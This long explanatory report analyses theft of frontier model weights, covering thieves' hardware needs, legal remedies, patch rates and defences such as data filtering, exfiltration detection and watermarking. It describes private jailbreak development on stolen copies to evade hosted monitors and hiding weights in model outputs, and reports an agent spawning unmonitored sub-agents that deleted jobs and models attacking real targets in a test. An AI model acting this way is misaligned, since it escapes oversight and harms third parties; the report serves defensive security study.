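Recalling a model after a secret theft could help the thief. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, it also suspended Mythos 5, which trusted partners were using to find and fix security flaws. If a state had secretly held a copy of Mythos 5, it could have kept searching for flaws after those defenders lost access. A company and a government that knew about the theft would have had a strong reason to leave the defenders connected, but if they didn't know, switching the model off for everybody would look like the safe choice.

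A secret theft would also make it hard for the thief to get repairs. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and other models on a hacking challenge, with their normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. According to ai.rud.is, in 10 of 122 runs a model acted on its own against real targets online. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. This is about the closest public evidence of what a copy without outside safeguards might do. Anthropic can repair the versions it hosts, but a state that had secretly stolen the weights in June couldn't ask for the repair without revealing the theft.

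A secret theft is also easier to repeat, because the victim doesn't know to fix whatever let the thief in. The thief may be able to use the same way in to take the next checkpoint. An intruder who got into Anthropic before April 2026 and stayed unnoticed until the autumn could have taken the Mythos preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The losses of successive models would then also share a cause, and a developer that treated the risk to each release as independent would underestimate how much it could lose.

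An incident at Anthropic suggests that a company might not notice unauthorized access until an outsider reports it. In April, contractors got into Mythos Preview without permission and had access for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and then cut them off within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

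In the second incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents outside the company's automated monitoring, and people noticed only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs, as ai.rud.is recounts. Copying a file deletes nothing, so a theft of weights wouldn't be noticed this way. Anthropic might still prevent or detect one, since it also limits how much data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to the weights. But its public report redacts caveats on six of the ten controls it lists, so outsiders can't judge how well these would work.

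How much comfort should a developer take from a quiet year? Suppose it starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance that a state has copied its weights, and that its monitoring would catch half of such thefts. If no alarm has sounded (and false alarms don't matter here), the chance of a theft becomes:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 5.3%

If the monitoring would catch only one theft in ten, the same calculation gives 9.1%, barely below the starting 10%. The figures are invented, but any company with weak detection learns very little from the absence of alerts. Most companies don't know how weak their detection is against a first-rate intelligence agency.

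### Would a state keep its copy to itself?

A state that steals a model has good reasons not to share it. The model gives the state an advantage only over rivals who don't have it. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft and help the victim work out how it happened. It would also give the model to criminals and terrorists, who might use it against the state that stole it. The people who leaked LLaMA and Mistral's model didn't have these reasons to keep the weights secret.

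For some kinds of harm, a secret theft by a state is much less bad than a public leak. Fraud, harassment and attempts by lone individuals to make weapons become more likely as more people get a model, and a careful state would share it with few people. Secret theft is worse for things that states themselves want to do, such as breaking into power grids or reading another country's messages. A government with these aims is among the most dangerous single holders a model could have, because it already has the staff and data centres to make full use of it.

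The restraint may not last, because secrets can be stolen from states too. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the NSA had kept secret. Within a month, one of them was used in WannaCry, an attack that locked up computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. The US government later blamed North Korea. Microsoft had repaired the Windows flaw that the tool exploited two months before the attack, so computers with the update were safe, but no equivalent repair would stop a stolen model from working.

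Using the stolen model also makes it harder to guard, because the state has to give access to engineers, military units and perhaps its national AI companies, and any of them could leak it. A company might also train its own model on the stolen model's answers and publish that model, which would spread some of the abilities without the stolen weights leaving the state's control.

However, a leak of the state's copy would probably matter less the later it happened. If the state had a 10% chance each year of losing its copy, the chance over three years would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. But if the best open models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, a copy that escaped in the third year would probably add little to what anyone could already download. On those assumptions, only the first year matters much, and the chance of a leak in that year is 10%. This probably understates the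 risk for a model with a rare and dangerous ability, which public models might take longer to match.

If only one state has the stolen weights, it is also possible to negotiate with that state. Wasil and colleagues say that once weights have spread, responding may take major international coordination among everyone who has them. That is a single negotiation when one state has the weights, but it is impossible to negotiate with everyone who downloaded them from a torrent.

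The secrecy that limits the spread of a stolen model also makes negotiation harder. To negotiate, the victim's government has to know about the theft, be confident about who did it, and be willing to reveal something about how it knows. The state can deny everything. Even if it agreed to delete the model, no inspector could prove that it had kept no second copy. An agreement could more realistically limit what the state does with the model, but the precedent for that is mixed. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither of their governments would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by late 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the deal. A promise about how a stolen model is used would be harder to check, because the model would run inside the state's own data centres.

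Both sides might want one kind of agreement, covering serious faults in the model. If the developer found, for instance, that the model sometimes attacks targets nobody asked it to attack, the state running the stolen copy would be among the first to suffer, so it would have a reason to listen to a warning and perhaps even to accept a repaired version. But its government would have to admit to the theft, or at least stop denying it, and it would have good reason to distrust any file from the company it had robbed.

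## Which corrections weaken over months instead of vanishing?

Bans, filters and updates stop applying to a stolen copy the day someone gets it running, but five other limits weaken more slowly. The thief needs hardware and know-how, newer models overtake the stolen one, lawyers and hosting companies can obstruct its use, and defenders may have had time to prepare. Most of these limits can hold back a casual user for months or years, but a well-funded state for only days or weeks.

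### How much hardware does a stolen model need?

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, makes a good test because it is very large and anyone can download it. It has 2.8 trillion weights. Accelerators, the data-centre chips that run AI models, have to keep all of those weights in fast memory. With 192 gigabytes on each accelerator, the sum is:

- at 4 bits per weight: 2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes, which needs 8 accelerators
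- at 8 bits per weight: 2.8 × 10¹² × 1 byte = 2.8 terabytes, which needs 15

The real file is slightly bigger than the first figure because Moonshot stored most of the weights at 4 bits but left some at 16. The chipmaker AMD (2026) puts the total at 1.56 terabytes. Eight 192-gigabyte accelerators hold only 1.536 terabytes, and users' conversations take up memory too. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the vLLM project, which makes a free program for running AI models, gives the minimum as eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have about 288 gigabytes each, or 16 of the smaller B200s.

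K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token, which saves a lot of computation but no memory, because different tokens use different weights and all of them have to be loaded.

Older chips also work if there are enough of them. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* gives instructions for using 32 H200s, and the cloud company Hyperstack ran the model on 32 H100s, which are even older, for $64 an hour. At that price, the $10,000 budget RAND gives a lone professional hacker would pay for six and a half days. A year would cost about $560,000, which the crime syndicates RAND describes could afford.

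One running copy of a model, called an instance, can serve many users at once. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a test in which an instance on eight accelerators handled 48 replayed sessions of AI coding agents at a time. It produced 541 tokens a second in total, or about 47 million a day. A criminal group could use that capacity to search extensively for software flaws.

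A public service needs much more. Suppose ten million people use a model and 1% of them are active at any moment, each with a session as heavy as the ones in that test:

100,000 sessions ÷ 48 × 8 ≈ 16,700 accelerators

The number of users is invented, and ordinary chats use less computing power than coding sessions, so the true figure might be several times lower. It would still be far more than a thief could easily rent without attracting attention. Moonshot itself ran short of capacity and paused new subscriptions within days of the launch, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). An analyst at the research firm Omdia said Moonshot lacked the chips for the surge, probably because it hadn't foreseen how popular K3 would be.

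Limits on chips, such as export controls, could therefore stop a thief from offering a stolen model to millions of people or running huge numbers of agents with it, but they barely hinder a thief running a single instance. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the scale. That weakens the commercial motive for theft, but a state that wants to use the model to break into power grids doesn't need to compete on price.

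The hardware limit weakens as chips get cheaper and people find ways to compress the model. LLaMA went from data-centre chips to laptops in days, but K3 is unlikely to do the same because it already comes at 4 bits per weight. Compressing to 2 bits usually makes a model much less accurate, and K3 would still take up 700 gigabytes. Some developers have reportedly run K3 on clusters of consumer graphics chips, according to the newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but memory will probably remain an obstacle for most individuals for years.

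### What the thief has to learn

A weights file needs software that matches the model's exact structure, and someone who steals a closed model gets no help from the company that made it in adapting that software. K3's structure was unusual enough to break assumptions throughout SGLang, another free program for running models. SGLang and vLLM could still run K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights because Moonshot had worked with their developers beforehand.

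The SGLang team's experience gives some idea of what the thief would face. The team's first working version produced 44 tokens a second for a single user, and a long series of improvements raised that to about 113. Bad software makes a stolen model slower and more expensive to run, but even 44 tokens a second is much faster than people can read.

Errors may be a bigger nuisance for a thief than slowness. In an early version of one component, a slightly wrong formula made the model's running memory drift while every output still looked correct. The SGLang team could consult the model's developer and compare results with public test scores. A thief might be unable to do either, and could use a damaged copy for weeks without realising it.

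This protection also depends on what else the thief took. Anlatan lost the code behind its service along with its image model, and Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal a leading company's weights has probably taken many of its technical secrets too. The post is informal, but the guess is sensible, since running a model takes both the weights and the software. A competent team could probably get the model working within days if it had the code, and a few weeks seems more likely if it didn't, although nobody has published a measurement for a stolen closed model.

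The tools around a model, such as programs that let it edit files and run commands, are easier to replace. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model scored 67.5 on a programming test with Moonshot's own tool and 67.3 with a public one. On Moonshot's in-house test, K3 did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Moonshot's tool. A thief who didn't get the developer's tools would lose very little performance on work like this.

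Training the model further takes more skill. The LMSYS post describes a 12-hour run on 64 accelerators that raised K3's score on a mathematics competition from 13 problems out of 30 to 23. Some of the gain may have come from learning to be brief, because the test counted any answer longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong, and vLLM notes that K3 thinks at length and gets cut off more often than it gets the answer wrong. The run is good evidence that outsiders can train a model of this size with public software, but weaker evidence that they could make a leading model more intelligent.

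Knowing how to build a better successor is probably the longest-lasting part of the developer's know-how. Building one takes training data, experimental results and researchers who know which ideas have failed. Banerjee writes that the weights reveal the model's architecture but not much else about how the developer made it. A rival that already trains large models has much of this knowledge, so the developer would be far better protected against a criminal group lacking it than against a state with a strong AI industry.

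### How quickly does a stolen model become obsolete?

A stolen model doesn't improve unless the thief improves it. If someone had stolen the Mythos preview in April 2026, by September they would have been two versions behind Anthropic's trusted partners. Companies that publish their weights also keep catching up, so the thief's advantage over people who download those models shrinks.

How fast this happens depends on the ability. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. By Moonshot's figures, the two models scored about the same on several programming tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3 and Fable 5 scored 88.0. But K3 scored ten points lower than Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when neither model could use tools.

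These comparisons probably understate what a thief would gain, because Moonshot tested Fable 5 as customers get it, with its safeguards on. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35, but Fable 5 fell back to an older model on more than a third of the tasks, which may well have lowered its score. Someone running the stolen weights wouldn't have this fallback.

The gap was much wider in hacking tests that ran the closed models without those safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can develop working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The best earlier open model scored 24%, and the leading closed models scored well above both. In a separate multi-step exercise, K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed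 models succeeded six or seven times. Moonshot launched K3 a hundred days after Anthropic announced the Mythos preview, so a lead of more than three months in hacking looks realistic.

It may not last much longer than a year. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic has an interest in making its warnings sound urgent, but the forecast is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' estimate that open models generally trail closed ones by less than a year.

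A stolen model stays just as capable after newer models overtake it. If it could help someone plan a blackout in its first week, it can give the same help five years later. But the theft makes less difference by then, because a criminal could get similar help elsewhere. For hacking, the danger itself may also fall, since defenders keep fixing the flaws the model can find. This applies less to biology, because people's immune systems aren't updated every month the way software is, so a model that could help design a pathogen would stay dangerous for longer.

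The thief can also use the stolen model to catch up. Banerjee imagines a company with an unreleased model that makes its AI research five times faster, and a lagging country that steals it and gets the same speedup. The stolen copy would still become obsolete, but the country's own models would arrive sooner. A developer can reasonably expect its lead to reduce the harm from the theft of an ordinary chatbot over time, but the theft of a model that is good at AI research could shrink that lead.

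### How far can lawyers and hosting companies help?

Meta got several websites to remove copies of LLaMA but couldn't get the rest taken down. Pressure on hosts may work somewhat better for today's largest models. Anyone with a decent laptop could run a compressed LLaMA, but hardly anyone owns the equipment to run K3, so most people who want to use it need a company to run it for them. The SGLang team thanked seven cloud companies, including Google Cloud, for serving K3 with its software. Companies like these would probably refuse to serve a model that everyone knew was stolen, because of the legal and reputational risk.

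That would keep a leaked model away from many ordinary users and legitimate businesses. It would work less well against someone who rents bare chips and loads the weights privately, because the cloud company may not know what its customer is running. A state with its own data centres can ignore it.

Trade-secret law works better than copyright against anyone with money to lose. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue anyone who uses a secret they knew, or had reason to know, was obtained improperly. Courts can award damages and order them to stop. But the developer has to identify them and be able to bring them before a court, and it must sue within three years of when it discovered the misuse or should have discovered it. Courts are also slow. Linwei Ding was convicted more than three and a half years after he began copying from Google.

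A public leak also weakens the trade secret claim, because the law only protects information that isn't generally known. Once thousands of strangers have the weights, a court may decide that there is no secret left to protect from people who get them later, though the original thief would still be liable. A developer therefore has good reason to act in the first days, while few people have the weights and a court can still help.

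K3's licence shows how such legal pressure depends on who is using the model. Companies that sell access to K3 as a service and earn over $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". These terms make sense because businesses of that size usually obey contracts. Moonshot gave everyone else permission to use the model. The owner of a stolen model wouldn't do that, but refusing permission has little effect on someone who already plans to commit fraud.

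Modified versions slowly weaken these corrections. A host may not recognise the model after people retrain it, merge it with another or rename it. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give an unusual response to a secret passphrase, then enter the passphrase into a suspicious service to check whether the model is its own. This might help in court, although heavy retraining could remove the response. People could also use the leaked model's answers to train a smaller model that runs on a laptop and needs no host. After several months, the developer would be trying to control many related models and might no longer think the old model was worth the legal fees.

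### Project Glasswing and the defenders' head start

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic began a limited release of the Mythos preview, named Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

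The Mythos preview found several flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in wolfSSL, encryption software used in billions of devices. Mythos worked out how to exploit that flaw to forge the certificates that show a website is genuine, so a fake bank's site could look real. The maintainers of both programs have since fixed these flaws.

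The first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22, but fixing them has been much slower. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) explains that people have to confirm each flaw, report it and write a patch. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Many open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and use, depend on volunteers, and some of these volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down.

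Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. The security site Openwall (2026) copied the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Over those 164 days, maintainers patched 532 flaws, about 100 a month, while Anthropic reported around 650 a month. The patch count probably misses some repairs, since maintainers don't always announce them. Still, most of the reported flaws were apparently unpatched nearly seven months after the project began.

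These figures allow a rough estimate of a theft's effect. If maintainers patch *r* flaws a month and the theft lets the attacker start *m* months earlier, then *r* × *m* more flaws are unpatched when the attacker begins. At 100 patches a month, losing six months of head start leaves about 600 more flaws unpatched in these open-source projects. That is a lot, but far fewer than the 4,458 that would have been unpatched anyway. On this evidence, slow patching reduced the value of the head start for volunteer-run software more than a theft would have.

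A theft would do more harm where defenders work fast, because it would cut short a head start that they are turning into safer software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing the preview. Companies repairing their own code with one of Anthropic's public models patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Patches can also help the attacker. When a maintainer publishes a repair, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and many users take weeks to install updates. Anthropic found that the preview could turn flaws that were known but not yet widely patched into working attacks. While only defenders have the model, relatively few people can do this quickly. After a theft, the attacker may be able to use each new patch to attack users before they install it.

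If the theft is public, defenders at least know they have to hurry. The developer would also have little reason to keep rationing the model among them, and could open it to thousands more security teams. In June, Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools, but it was adding only about 150 more organisations and didn't launch a wider three-tier programme until October. After a secret theft, nothing would prompt the developer to widen access faster.

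### Can the theft weaken the developer's own copies?

Someone with the weights can make millions of attempts to attack the model in private, whereas every attempt on a hosted model goes through the developer's servers, where a monitor may detect the pattern and ban the account. They can also look inside the model and calculate how small changes to a request would alter the answer, which ordinary customers can't do. The developer's copy has the same weights, so a trick that defeats the stolen copy's training to refuse harmful requests will probably work on the developer's copy too.

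The stolen model and the hosted one are more closely related than the models in O'Brien and colleagues' story, where people used one company's leaked model to attack a different company's. The hosted service still has its filters, so an attacker who gets past the model's own refusals may still be stopped by a classifier. If the thief also took the classifiers, they can test attacks on a copy of the entire system and send only the ones that work.

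Weight theft could make misuse of the developer's own service much harder to spot. Developers often get some warning of a new jailbreak from the failed attempts that come before it. A thief can make those attempts on the stolen copy, so the developer sees only a few successful requests from accounts with no suspicious history.

The danger probably grows over the first few weeks, as attackers find the model's weaknesses, and then falls when the developer replaces the stolen version on its servers. A successor trained from the same weights may share some of those weaknesses, so a model trained from scratch would be safer. But that takes months, and until then the developer must either withdraw a product that customers depend on or defend one that attackers can study for as long as they like.

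### From day one to year one

The timetable below covers a hypothetical case in which the weights of a leading closed model about the size of K3 are stolen or leaked, but not the software that runs it. Entries marked "evidence" rest on a documented case or count, usually involving a different model. The others are judgements, and the dates in the secret column are especially uncertain because no such theft has become public.

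| Time | Public leak | Secret theft by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | **Evidence:** copies spread beyond the developer's reach, as LLaMA's did. **Judgement:** few of the people who have the file can run it yet. | **Judgement:** the state has enough chips but is still working on the software. The developer and the defenders carry on as before. |
| Week one | **Evidence:** large sites remove copies when the developer asks, as Hugging Face did for Meta. **Judgement:** the most skilled groups may have a slow version running on rented chips, and defenders begin emergency repairs. | **Judgement:** a slow version may be running. Engineers start removing its refusals and studying the weaknesses it shares with the hosted copy. |
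| Month three | **Evidence:** people have made modified versions, as they did within weeks of getting LLaMA. **Judgement:** major cloud companies still refuse to serve the original, but some hosts carry versions they don't recognise. | **Evidence:** most reported open-source flaws are still open, judging by the Glasswing count. **Judgement:** the state has found many of them too, and the defenders' head start is largely gone. |
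| Year one | **Evidence:** open models have roughly caught up on general tests, if the gap stays under a year. **Judgement:** the developer has mostly stopped sending notices, and the leaked copy matters mainly if it has a rare dangerous ability. | **Evidence:** open models have caught up here as well, on the same assumption. **Judgement:** the state has moved on to a newer model, perhaps one that the stolen copy helped it build. |

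## Can a correction be built to survive theft?

Nobody has shown how to repair or switch off a model that is already running on a thief's machine. Developers can still make theft less likely, find out about it in time to act, and use safeguards that theft doesn't remove. The best-tested safeguard that remains in a stolen model is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model doesn't learn it. This makes a small model much harder to misuse, but someone who has the missing material can teach it to the model for less than $100.

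Filtering training data is a precaution rather than a correction. The developer has to choose what to remove before training, so filtering can't fix a fault that nobody expected. For example, removing pathogen research from GPT-4o's training data wouldn't have stopped the model from flattering people.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Someone who can retrain a stolen copy can cheaply remove its refusal training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make such safeguards last. They gave a model an initial safeguard, then repeatedly simulated an attacker retraining the model and adjusted the weights so that the safeguard would survive. They tested the resulting model against up to 26 attacks and reported that the safeguard lasted through hundreds of retraining steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small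 batch of text.

Four months later, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested this defence and a similar one. Small changes in the test set-up made both much less effective, and some results contradicted the original claims. Qi and colleagues accepted that such defences may still make attacks harder, but they wanted developers to make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

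A thief with a private copy has the weekend, and only one attack has to work.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, took a different approach. (The lead author is Kyle O'Brien of the research group EleutherAI, not the O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment corrections*.) They reasoned that a model which had never learned something would be harder to turn to misuse than one trained to keep quiet about it. They tested this on biology related to weapons, using fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones:

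1. They drew up a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 scientific documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them.
2. Their strong filter deleted everything flagged, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training. A weaker version used a small classifier to rescue harmless documents in the final stage.
3. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the filters and some without.

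When the models had to judge possible answers one at a time, the filtered ones did no better than chance on the biology questions. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Even with the classifier, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

The team then retrained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. The team also tried teaching a model false biology but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

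305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a thief who already had suitable text could train on that much for less than $100. The *Deep Ignorance* team thinks the text may be harder to get. Its dataset, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

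A frontier model would cost more to retrain. If the original training cost $500 million and relearning took the same 1/1,800 share, the thief would pay about $280,000. That is far more than the $10,000 RAND assumes a lone professional hacker would have, but a crime syndicate or a state could afford it. Nobody has published a test at that scale, so the true figure could be very different.

### The 2026 follow-ups

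Deleting whole documents is crude, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was less effective, with a corresponding fraction of about 1/30.

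Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a second defence. Ordinary training makes a model better at predicting the text it reads. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had filtered out, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

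| Weights in the model | After filtering alone | After DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 |

The growing ratio is encouraging, since leading models are far larger than these. But 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text the largest model trained on. When Glarou and Jaggi retrained their two largest models for longer, DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical questions had also disappeared by the end.

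The least encouraging result comes from models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained such models with up to 3 billion weights and left out proteins from viruses. This made the models worse with viral proteins, especially the larger models, and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance in 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre chip, at a cost of $47 to $79. Biologists publish protein sequences in open databases, so this safeguard lacks the protection of scarce data that *Deep Ignorance* was counting on.

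The studies differ on whether larger models relearn more easily. Rathi and Radford found that bigger language models needed a smaller share of their original training to relearn a subject, but Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rose with size on one of their main tests. Neither trend is a reliable guide to a model hundreds of times larger.

### What filtering can't remove

A thief can also give a filtered model the missing knowledge as text. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. The paper points out that someone who already has the text may not need the model much. That is less reassuring for a very capable model, which could explain a difficult paper to a beginner or help when an experiment goes wrong.

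Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics made the model less able to use the supplied text, but none of the combinations tested withstood every attack.

A developer that hosts its model could use this weakness to its advantage by training the model without the sensitive material and keeping that material in a separate database, which the model could read only when working for vetted users. Someone who stole just the weights would then get less than a trusted customer has. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would have got more than a trusted customer had. The developer could also close the database at any time.

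Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It works poorly against tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. It probably works poorly against hacking too, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as writing and repairing one. Filtering might therefore make a stolen model less useful for biological weapons while doing little about the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

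### Encrypting the weights while they run

Developers can encrypt a weights file in storage, but the chips have to decrypt it to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server can copy it then. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting the weights inside a protected area of the chip that even the server's administrator can't read. Before the chip receives the key, it has to prove that it is genuine and is running approved software.

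Nvidia has included this technology in its main data-centre chips since the H100. Microsoft began renting out H100 machines with the feature in 2024, mostly to customers who wanted to hide their data from the cloud company. Some Nvidia chips also check that their basic software is authorised before they start. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that not every server uses such protections. Anthropic published early research on running models this way in June 2025, but no leading developer is publicly known to serve its best model entirely under this protection.

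In October 2025, however, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat the protected areas on current Intel and AMD processors, which Nvidia's system partly relies on. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a remote intruder than against a state with an agent inside the data centre.

A developer could go further and tie the weights to approved chips, so that the encrypted file would be useless anywhere else. The developer could even keep a form of recall if each chip needed a new key from it every day. If someone stole the servers holding the encrypted weights, the developer could withhold the next key, and the model would stop. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to a shutdown that survives theft, but no leading developer is known to have deployed it.

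The protection applies only to the encrypted file. A thief who gets the decrypted weights even once can run them on any suitable chip. Film studios have the same problem with copy protection, since one person who makes an unprotected copy can share it with anyone.

### Catching the weights on their way out

A developer can also limit how much data leaves its machines. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through the network. But a hosted model has to send answers to users, and a strict limit would cut some users off. The paper suggests compressing the answers, since text compresses much more than weights do. It also proposes keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which would send it questions, receive very short replies, and write the full answers for users.

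An intruder who controls a server might stay under such a limit by hiding pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. A second, separately protected server can use the same model and seed to check whether the model would have produced a given answer. In the paper's experiments, tiny rounding differences left more than one plausible choice for only about 2% of tokens, so an intruder could hide little in the answers.

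On a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the share of outgoing data that could carry hidden information to under 0.5% and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of legitimate tokens. At that rate, smuggling a one-terabyte model out of a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Someone who began copying the Mythos preview this way in April 2026 would have finished in late October, when the model was two versions behind.

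Checking takes less compute than generating, because the model can process a finished answer in one pass and the developer only has to check a sample. The check also catches faulty servers, so a developer has a reason to run it even if they doubt anyone is trying to steal the weights.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves on the method by letting a developer check after every answer, for as long as it likes, while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a set level. Some very slow leaks still went unnoticed for at least 250 answers. They carried only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.02 bits, a one-terabyte model would take:

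8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 0.02 = 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

A service running 2,000 copies of a model, each producing 47 million tokens a day, would need more than 11 years to send enough tokens to leak the weights through its output. But an encryption key is only a few hundred bits long, so it could leak the same way quickly. A company that relies on encrypted weights would need another way to protect its keys.

Compression makes theft faster, so all of these times could be shorter in practice.

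Rinberg and colleagues say their system isn't enough on its own. It detects one way of smuggling out weights and doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive. Someone also has to respond to the alarms. A developer could hold back suspicious answers until they pass the check, or limit the accounts that receive them. Slowing a theft from a day to several months helps most if the security team uses that time to find the intruder.

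### Marking each copy

If the weights get out, a watermark like the one in Mistral's leaked model can help. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model, spread thinly across many weights. The message recorded the time and the place where the developer had stored that copy, so each data centre could have its own mark. Adding it took a tenth of a second. After training the model further on 1.2 million tokens, they could still read the whole message without errors.

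That was a fairly light round of training, and they didn't test whether someone could remove the mark on purpose. They also tried making the weights harder to compress, which helped only modestly. Finally, they tried regularly rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, but found that an attacker could undo the rearrangement.

A watermark identifies a stolen copy but doesn't stop anyone from running it. A developer could use it to decide which data centre to investigate, a court could treat it as evidence of ownership, and a cloud company could use it to recognise a file it shouldn't host. But reading this kind of watermark requires access to the weights. A state that keeps its copy in its own data centre won't hand over the weights for inspection, so watermarks are far more useful after a public leak.

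### What the law requires after a theft

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and say most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary. A few governments have begun to turn some of these practices into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, both deal with stolen weights, but in very different ways.

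| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Companies that sign it and have models with "systemic risk", which EU law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| When a company must report a theft | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the removal of weights |
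| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 5 days after the company becomes aware |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Legal force | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers | Voluntary, but signing helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act |

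The hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall below both thresholds.

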